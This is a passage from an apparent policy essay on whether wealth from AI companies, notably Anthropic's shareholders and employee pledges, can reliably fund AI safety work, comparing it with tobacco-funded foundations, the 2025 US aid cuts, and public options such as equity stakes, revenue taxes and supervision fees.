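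Outsiders may distrust an organization funded by industry even if it is formally independent. In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said it was independent, but the WHO refused to work with it and advised governments to do the same. AI is far more useful than cigarettes, and AI companies have been more open about its dangers than tobacco companies were about theirs. Still, even a sound safety test may be of little use if nobody trusts the people who paid for it.

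Officials in Washington who dislike effective altruism also have an easy reason to ignore research that Anthropic's employees fund. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that President Trump's White House has sharply criticized the movement.

### Money that falls with share prices

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. Over those three days, the company's fund and its employees' pledges lost $12 billion in value, more than 100 times the two institutes' yearly budget. Nuclear security lost one expected donor when FTX collapsed, and a crash in AI shares would affect many more groups at once.

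How much this matters depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because AI has stopped improving, the danger may have shrunk too, and safety researchers can manage with less. If they fall because of a recession, the need is unchanged. If they fall because an AI system has caused a disaster, or because governments are about to restrict the industry, donors will be short of money when researchers and regulators need it most.

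Donors could protect themselves by selling early and holding ordinary investments, as most endowments do. The lockups prevent this for now, and once they end, an owner who expects AI to transform the economy may not want to sell. The Public Benefit Fund's design also works against diversifying, since the fund receives more Anthropic shares as the price rises. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* highlights the cost of this giving to the company's other investors, who may one day press the board not to add to it.

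Public budgets are also unreliable, as CEPI and the American institute have found. But a government can borrow in a crisis, and its tax revenue does not depend on one industry. Work to reduce a risk is less likely to lose all its funding at once if it has both private and public money.

### Orders and secrets

More money doesn't give a charity the powers of a government. A $144 billion fund has no more right than a private citizen to inspect a competitor's model, read intelligence reports or fine a developer.

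AI donors know the secrets of their own companies, and they can pay for lawsuits, campaigns and experts who advise regulators. Companies can also let outsiders in voluntarily. Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the whole industry does. That position is reasonable for a company with competitors, and it is also a strong reason to have a public body, because only governments can require every company to act together.

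### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that a large gift can be objectionable even when it does good. A donor may take over a decision that belongs to citizens jointly, or may treat the recipients as unable to judge their own interests. Her objection is about who has power over whom, so good intentions don't remove it. Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that private bodies doing the state's work lack the authority to decide on everyone's behalf, however competent they are.

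Defenders of private giving can answer that public bodies are not always more accountable. The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models, and voters have no say in what the American institute tests. Power is also less concentrated when thousands of employees each choose their own charities than when one foundation's board decides, though the employees share an employer and own the same stock.

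Much safety research does not take decisions away from anyone. A scientist who measures whether a model can break into a computer network establishes a fact that the public is better off knowing. Deciding whether a company may release such a model is different because the release puts people at risk who never agreed to it. Saunders-Hastings's objection is strongest for decisions of this kind, and a larger endowment does not resolve it.

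### What happened when the United States cut foreign aid

The American aid cuts of 2025 are the best recent test of whether large foundations can replace a government that withdraws. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which the Gates Foundation helps to fund, estimated in July 2025 that American health aid would fall by more than $9 billion in a single year. That was more than the Gates Foundation's entire budget of about $8.7 billion.

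The Gates Foundation, the largest in global health, maintained its own funding but did not try to replace US funding. It said that no foundation or group of foundations could supply the money, staff and expertise that the United States had provided. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next 20 years and then close, instead of lasting for decades after his death. Its 2026 budget rose about 3%, to $9 billion. It pledged $1.6 billion to Gavi and $912 million to the Global Fund, the same amounts it had pledged in the previous round.

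Smaller donors tried to rescue particular projects. Emergency funds raised more than $125 million in about eight months, or about 1% of the estimated cut. The Gates Foundation also gave interim money to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries rely on for basic data on births, deaths and disease. The surveys were much easier to save than a national supply of HIV drugs because they had trained staff and a fixed budget.

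Foundations could not replace American foreign aid because it was too large, but public spending on AI testing is small enough for AI donors to replace all of it next year. If the British and American institutes closed, a private laboratory could hire their staff and copy their tests within months, but it could not reproduce the British institute's links to GCHQ or the EU AI Office's power to fine companies.

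The cuts also show that a foundation may choose not to give more even when it can afford to. Gates had several reasons, including not wanting to excuse governments from paying, and AI donors might reach the same conclusion. A finance minister who cancels a programme because rich people could fund it has no promise that they will.

### Turning private gains into public money

Governments could instead take a share of AI companies' gains and decide for themselves how to spend it. One proposal came from OpenAI, which might give the US government some of its shares, according to a July report covered by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. The Ukrainian outlet УНН (2026), summarizing the Financial Times story in *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій*, reports that the company wanted to win the Trump administration's support and that the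 talks included a fund to distribute the proceeds.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $27 billion at the value the company put on its shares at the end of 2025. But a government that owns part of an AI company has the same conflict of interest as the donors, since strict regulation would lower the value of its shares. Norway avoids much of this problem with its oil wealth by taxing the oil companies heavily and investing the proceeds abroad, across thousands of companies.

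In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a tax that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, a 3% tax would raise about $2 billion a year from Anthropic alone. A levy of one-eighth of 1% would raise $84 million a year, enough to fund the Institute for Progress's entire plan for the American institute.

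Congress could spend the money from the tax on anything, and would probably spend most of it on things other than reducing catastrophic risk. A fee that pays only for supervision is smaller and easier to defend. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A cap based on income would work badly for AI, because a developer that makes a loss could owe nothing however dangerous its models are. Revenue, or the computing power used for training, would be a better basis.

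A regulator funded by fees may become too close to the companies that pay them, and critics have long said this about the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies have paid the agency to review their products since 1992, and their fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing new medicines. But the law that created the fees also limits how far they can replace public money, because the agency may collect them only if it spends a minimum amount of ordinary public money on the same work.
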